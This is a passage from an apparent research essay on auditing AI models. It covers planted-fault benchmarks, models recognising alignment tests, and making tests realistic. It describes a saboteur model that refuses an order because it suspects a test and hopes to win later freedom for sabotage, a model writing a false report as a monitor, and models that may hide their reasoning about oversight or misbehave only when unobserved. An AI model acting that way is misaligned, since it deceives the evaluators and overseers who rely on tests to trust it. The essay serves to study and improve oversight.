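Results don't always carry over from one kind of planted fault to another. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse. A developer who had tested tools only on the easiest group would have chosen ones that barely helped with the hardest group or made the results worse. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow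 training changes a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be more diffuse and harder to find.

There is some evidence for transfer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency for some conversations to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". Treutlein and colleagues' audit found that one of the supposedly sound models had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a later method that trains models to report what they have learned, and says it works across very different kinds of further training. That result is encouraging, but it still concerns behaviours acquired in deliberate training.

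These discoveries show that auditors can find natural faults, but we can't calculate a detection rate from them. The researchers could calculate the rate of seven out of ten because they had planted ten faults, but nobody knows how many unplanted faults Claude 4 had.

Scoring against an answer key can also penalise correct reports. Suppose researchers plant flattery in a model that already invents citations. An auditor that reports only the invented citations has found a real fault, but it scores zero because that fault isn't in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that their models may have such faults from before the planting. An auditor trained on this score would learn to ignore natural faults whenever they distracted it from planted ones, which is nearly the opposite of what its developers want.

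Planted faults are therefore better for exposing a poor auditor than for certifying a good one. If an auditor misses most of the faults that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it when it reports none in a new model. Good results mean more when they hold across several methods of planting faults, and when the final test uses a method that the auditor's developers have never seen.

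### Models that recognise a test

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs received an order to release another model without permission. In its private reasoning, it considered whether the order was real or a test, and noted that refusing would make it look trustworthy if this was a test and could give it more freedom to commit sabotage later. It then refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. A sorting network can't reason about whether it is being tested, so it couldn't mislead an evaluator in this way.

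Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to measure such recognition. They counted how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During one stretch of training for OpenAI's o3 model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, explain that this stretch trained general ability and included no alignment tests. The model never mentioned alignment testing during tests of ability, so it hadn't just started calling everything an alignment test.

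Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the ones it does. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 9.8% to 7.9%, even though the model is no better. An evaluator that rewards good behaviour in tests would reward this change as if it were a real improvement.

Experiments show that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn says that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and less common when they inserted such remarks. The effect was clear but far from total. The researchers also removed examples that mentioned testing from the data for a short run of alignment training, but the remarks still became more common as training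 continued.

Other results are less worrying. The o3 model's rate of misbehaviour stayed the same or rose in many of the tests where it reasoned most about oversight, so recognising a test didn't reliably make it behave well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as usual. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the test. The effect of recognising a test probably depends on the model and the test, which makes it hard to correct for.

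### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

More recent results for spoken recognition are mixed. Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Anthropic reports significantly more spoken recognition in Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. These percentages come from different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with the 20.6% for o3.

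A fall in the rate can also mean that a model has stopped mentioning its suspicions. In one test, o3 had an incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of its capabilities training and its release, the share of samples in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to leave out its reasoning about oversight and grading. In another test, which gave the model a reason to underperform, both rates rose.

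A model's internal activity can reveal some of what it leaves out. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural tests. Anthropic says this recognition is significant in the later Mythos 5 and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models it studied, simple classifiers could use internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. This shows the information was present, but the models may not have used it.

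Planting a behaviour can help here as well. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity during tests until the model behaved as it did with real users. They knew how the model behaved outside tests because they had trained it, so they could tell that the adjustment worked. The same question of transfer arises here, because the adjustment might not work on recognition that developed without anyone planting it.

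### Making tests look like real use

The obvious remedy is to write more realistic tests, and their realism can be checked because the origin of each conversation is known. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three companies' model families.

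A developer could set up a second adversarial game, in which one model writes tests and a discriminator tries to tell them from real conversations. Resemblance is the right goal for a test that is supposed to pass for real use, though it was a poor substitute for quality when the aim was good photographs. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a measure of this kind, the realism win rate, which its researchers used to measure how much an auditor's tests improved when it had access to material from real deployments. Ivanov, a researcher who writes alignment tests, says in a forum comment that he has made some that models can't distinguish from production data.

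Starting from real conversations doesn't completely solve the problem. In one method, the model under test rewrites the last reply of a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still carried the style of the model that originally wrote it. Conversations with Claude looked more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, whichever model was judging. The difference remained even when they replaced the last nine messages. This style also affects their benchmark results, since a model can seem good or bad at recognising tests partly because of which models wrote the replies in the sampled real conversations.

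A test also has to match what the model believes, even when the model is wrong. Hobbhahn's team wrote a test for OpenAI's o4-mini that involved its successor. The model would not accept that anything was called o4 or o5 and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the team had to rewrite the scenario. Hobbhahn worries that any method of reducing recognition may only make it less visible. Recognition could also be hidden in the adversarial game if the model under test were also the discriminator. A model that recognised a test but called it real would make the test look more realistic than it was. Li and colleagues assume that their models answered honestly, and say that nobody has tested this assumption.

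Realistic tests may also miss the most serious faults. Suppose one real conversation in 100,000 gives a model a good opportunity for sabotage. A set of 2,100 typical conversations would have only about a 2% chance of including one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes simulated use to find out how often a model misbehaves in practice, and keeps traditional stress tests for rare dangers. But the unusual circumstances that make a stress test useful also give the model clues that it is being tested.

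Developers can get some realistic examples of rare dangers by turning real incidents into tests. These tests change in response to the model, as Hillis's did. But developers can use only the incidents they have caught. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that repeated training on such incidents could favour a model that misbehaves only when it correctly judges that nobody is monitoring it.
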